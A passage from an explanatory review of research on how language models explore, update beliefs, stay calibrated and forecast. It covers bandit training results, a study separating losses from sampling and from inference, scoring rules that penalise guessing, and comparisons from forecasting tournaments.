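| Before training | 63.1% | 0% |
| Worked UCB examples | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for pay-offs | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Rewarded for low regret | 81.1% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 85.7% | 9.4% |
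| UCB | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Greedy algorithm | 71.7% | 25.0% |

Training brought the model up to UCB's level on average, and sometimes above it. But the trained models also gave up on the best option in some runs, which the untrained model never did. With 64 runs per agent, the difference between 9.4 per cent and UCB's 4.7 per cent is six runs versus three, so the comparison with UCB is weak evidence. The contrast with the untrained model is more convincing because all four kinds of training made this failure more frequent.

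The model rewarded for matching UCB shows how this can happen. In 98 per cent of its explanations, it gave its own version of the formula, which replaces $\ln t$ in the bonus with $\ln(n+1)$. In the earlier example with options A and B, A's bonus then stays at 0.42 however long A goes unchosen, because $n$ stays at 1. B scores at least 0.5 as long as it gives a reward about half the time, so A may never be chosen again. The model's formula usually agrees with UCB, especially late in a game, when UCB mostly picks the option with the highest average. Rewarding agreement therefore did little to teach the model the $\ln t$ term, which matters in rare, unlucky games.

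Training encourages greedy choices because they score higher on average over a limited number of rounds. This is the loss of slack that Lehman and colleagues warned about in their example of the airline's fuel. In an open environment, giving up on an option does more harm than these scores indicate, because an option that was poor last month may since have become the best.

The models also varied in how well their skill carried over to unfamiliar kinds of pay-off. One that had learned the UCB calculation from examples with pay-offs of 0 or 1 made frequent arithmetic errors when pay-offs could be negative, and then did not use the results. Skill learned through reinforcement for matching UCB carried over better.

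### Whether larger models explore better

A few of these experiments compare models of different sizes from one family. Chen and colleagues come closest to varying only size. When they rewarded low regret without a teacher, the 7-billion-parameter model improved and the 3-billion-parameter model did not, although the smaller model had started at a similar level, or slightly higher on the easier problems. The smaller model could still learn by imitating UCB, so size determined whether a model could learn to explore from experience or needed demonstrations.

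In preliminary runs, Austin and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B explored too little, while Qwen3-14B did about as well as Qwen3-32B. On a task this simple, greater size helped only up to a point. *TextBandit* (2025) reports that a smaller model did better, with Qwen3-4B choosing the best option 89.2 per cent of the time and Qwen3-8B only 37.5 per cent. But the test did not allow written reasoning, and Qwen3-8B kept trying to reason anyway, so the result may reflect the test format more than the models' ability to explore.

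All the models in these comparisons are far smaller than the leading ones. The results are consistent with size helping a model benefit from practice, but they provide no evidence that size removes the bias towards options favoured early on.

### Gathering evidence and using it

In a bandit task, a bad result can come from collecting the wrong evidence or from misreading good evidence. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. In their task, a player can press four buttons, each of which shows red or green. One button shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. Some buttons are unavailable on each turn. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to identify the button that shows red more often, and only that answer is scored.

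Bayes' rule gives the right way to weigh the evidence. Each red from a button multiplies the odds that it is the biased one by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Three reds raise the probability from 25 per cent to 66 per cent. A single green then nearly cancels them, lowering the probability to 28 per cent.

An ideal player would name the right button in 67.8 per cent of games. Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have succeeded with the evidence each player collected. The gap between that figure and 67.8 per cent is the player's loss from poor sampling. If the player's actual success rate was lower still, the remaining gap is the loss from poor inference.

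| | Points lost through sampling | Points lost through inference |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Models with extended reasoning, on average | 5.1 | 2.9 |

People and the best models had similar overall success, at about 61 per cent, but people were better at choosing what to look at (sampling), while the models were better at drawing conclusions from what they had seen (inference). Every model tested sampled worse than people. In eight models run at both low and high reasoning effort, the higher setting reduced the inference loss by 10.9 points but the sampling loss by only 3.0. The models were not reasoning less about sampling, as gpt-oss-20b, for example, used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on it and 2,000 to 5,000 on its final answers.

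AdaExploreBench gave a similar result, since its agents reasoned fairly well from good evidence but seemed to choose uninformative tests. However, the button task measures an unusual kind of exploration, because the best strategy is to keep pressing whichever available button currently looks most likely to be biased. Trying every button evenly would be a reasonable start in an unfamiliar world, but it loses points in this task. The models here relied too little on their beliefs when choosing tests, unlike the models in the bandit experiments, which relied too much on an early belief.

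This experiment varied the amount of reasoning but kept the model fixed, so it does not isolate the effect of model size. It supports the claim that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can make a model weigh evidence well. It gives less reason to think that the same training teaches a model what evidence to seek.

### Teaching a model to update

A model trained on prediction can learn to update like a Bayesian if predicting its training data requires it, but language models often fall short. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to teach the skill directly. In their main task, an assistant recommends flights to a traveller whose preferences it doesn't know. In each of five rounds, it sees which of three flights the traveller would choose, and it should use that choice to improve its next recommendation.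 Models without this training improved little after the first round.

The researchers then trained models to imitate a program that calculated the Bayesian answer. This worked better than training them on the traveller's actual choices, which are always correct, even though the program often guesses wrong in the early rounds. If the traveller's first choice was both the cheapest flight and the earliest, the correct answer in the next round might depend on a preference for price that nobody could yet have inferred, so the model would learn little about weighing evidence from it. The program's answer depends only on what the choices so far have revealed.

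The skill carried over from flights to hotels and online shopping, which neither the training examples nor the program had covered. This goes beyond memorising flights, and it came from carefully designed training rather than a larger model. But the new tasks had the same form, in which a person with stable preferences weighs a list of features. If the traveller's tastes changed after the third round, a model that had learned to pool all the choices could make the same mistake as the coin learner.

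### Knowing when not to answer

A system is *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 answers with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 of them will be correct.

Older experiments suggest that calibration improves with model size and can worsen with post-training. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models of different sizes from one family on multiple-choice questions and found that the larger ones were better calibrated. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the pre-trained model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test and that post-training made its calibration noticeably worse. However, Kadavath and colleagues found that simply rescaling a post-trained model's probabilities removed much of the error. All of these results come from exam questions, which resemble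 a model's training data far more than unfamiliar situations do.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination partly to how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10 per cent sure of an answer therefore scores higher on average by guessing.

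They propose announcing a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 60 per cent sure expects to lose 0.6.

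Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. Under ordinary grading, it scores 60 if it abstains on those 40 and about 70 if it guesses. With the penalty of three points per wrong answer, guessing gains about 10 points and loses about 90, which brings the total to about −20, while abstaining still scores 60.

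OpenAI's summary of the work compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, scored slightly higher on accuracy but made almost three times as many errors as the newer model, which had learned to decline about half the time. Even the newer model was right in fewer than half of the cases it answered, so at a threshold of 0.75 both would have done better by never answering. These are small models from 2025, and the comparison can't separate the effects of size and training, but it shows that developers can reduce guessing substantially without increasing a model's knowledge.

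Better grading does not solve the harder problem of unfamiliar cases. The penalty rewards a model for acting on its confidence, but the model still has to estimate that confidence correctly. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent in positions it was about to lose, so a rule to answer only when confidence is above 75 per cent would not have stopped it.

### Scoring a forecast

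Forecasting tests calibration on events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have read the answers. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

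The score rewards honesty about uncertainty. If events of some kind really happen 70 per cent of the time, a forecaster who says 70 per cent will average 0.21. One who exaggerates and says 90 per cent will average 0.25, no better than a person who knows nothing. In general, for an event with probability $q$ and a forecast $p$,

$$\text{expected score} = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The forecaster can reduce only the second term. The first is the cost of chance.

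ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly gives models and people new questions about future events. It compares the models with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments. In October 2025, after adjustment for the difficulty of the questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. A calibrated forecaster who was 91 per cent sure of every answer would average about 0.08, and one who was 89 per cent sure about 0.10. The institute extrapolated at the time that models would catch up with the superforecasters around the end of 2026. Newer models have tended to score better, but they differ from older ones in data, training and reasoning as well as size, so the trend does not isolate the effect of scale.

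### Winning a tournament

The forecasting site Metaculus runs seasonal cups open to the public. In the summer cup of 2025, a system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth. It divided each question into smaller tasks and passed them to several models from different developers, so its result owed more to how the models were combined than to the size of any one. According to news reports in September 2026, an AI system won one of the cups outright.

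A win of this kind is impressive, but luck plays a large role in a single season. If 60 unrelated events each have a 70 per cent chance of happening, one forecaster might correctly say 70 per cent every time while an overconfident rival says 80 per cent. The rival gets the better Brier score if fewer than 15 of the events don't happen, and the chance of that is about one in six. Metaculus uses a different scoring rule, but the same thing can happen under any rule. With hundreds of entrants making different errors, the winner of one season has probably been lucky as well as skilful. Finishing near the top several times in a row would be stronger evidence.

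A program can also reread the news and revise every forecast each day, while a person with a job may leave an old forecast in place for weeks. This is useful to anyone who needs forecasts, but it has little to do with judgment. Reasoning would be better tested by comparing the program's and the person's forecasts made on the same day with the same information.

### The limits of any forecaster

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that some uncertainty is irreducible, so more intelligence soon stops helping. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially people working in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. An AI that beats individual entrants in a forecasting tournament does not refute this prediction, because combining many people's forecasts usually produces a more accurate forecast than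 most of them make alone.

The formula for the expected Brier score supports their premise, since no forecaster can remove the $q(1-q)$ term. But it doesn't show how close people already are to that limit. An average score of 0.08 could come almost entirely from chance or include a good deal of avoidable error.

The limit also depends on what a forecaster knows. Someone with the published polls might give a candidate a 70 per cent chance of winning an election, while someone with better polls might give the same candidate 95 per cent. Only part of what looks like chance is strictly aleatory, and a system that reads more sources could reduce the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where the missing information does not yet exist, for example when the result depends on a decision that nobody has made.

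### Questions that somebody has already thought of

Tournament questions test one kind of Knightian uncertainty. A modern tournament might well include Keynes's example of a European war, as a question about whether two countries will be fighting by December. If a forecaster is calibrated over hundreds of such questions, their estimates for one-off events can be more trustworthy than Keynes allowed. But tournament questions usually cover the next few months, not the twenty years of his copper example.

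Forecasting tests do not cover uncertainty about events nobody has conceived of. Before a question can appear, somebody has to imagine the event, define it precisely and set a date for deciding the answer. The forecaster receives Savage's table with its two columns already set and only has to fill in the probabilities. Kay and King's point about the wheel concerns the earlier step of imagining the event. A closer test would ask forecasters to write the questions themselves and later check which important events nobody had listed.

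Bogdan made a more direct attempt with a benchmark of 79 Knightian items, including one-off forecasts, invented scenarios, open-ended dilemmas and interactions with unpredictable opponents. A test on 45 items compared seven models at five lengths of reasoning. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the Knightian items by 17.3 percentage points, with a plausible range from 7.7 to 25.5, but did not lower it on control questions with definite answers. Bogdan's explanation is that when a reasoner cannot tell which of its considerations are reliable, each further one adds more noise than information.

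If this holds up, longer reasoning helps when the possibilities are known, as in the button task, and hurts when they are not. But accuracy is hard to define for some of these items. One of Bogdan's examples asks how to decide which of two patients should get the only ventilator, and whether an answer is correct depends on the marker's standard. The drop in accuracy may reflect longer answers that hedge more, which a marker could penalise even when hedging is appropriate.

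The effect also did not consistently increase with model size. It was clear in the capable medium and large models, weaker in the two leading systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. The models differ in too many other ways for this to show what scaling does, and the study's only author was testing his own theory. The study deserves much less weight than the bandit and button experiments, whose correct answers do not depend on anyone's opinion.
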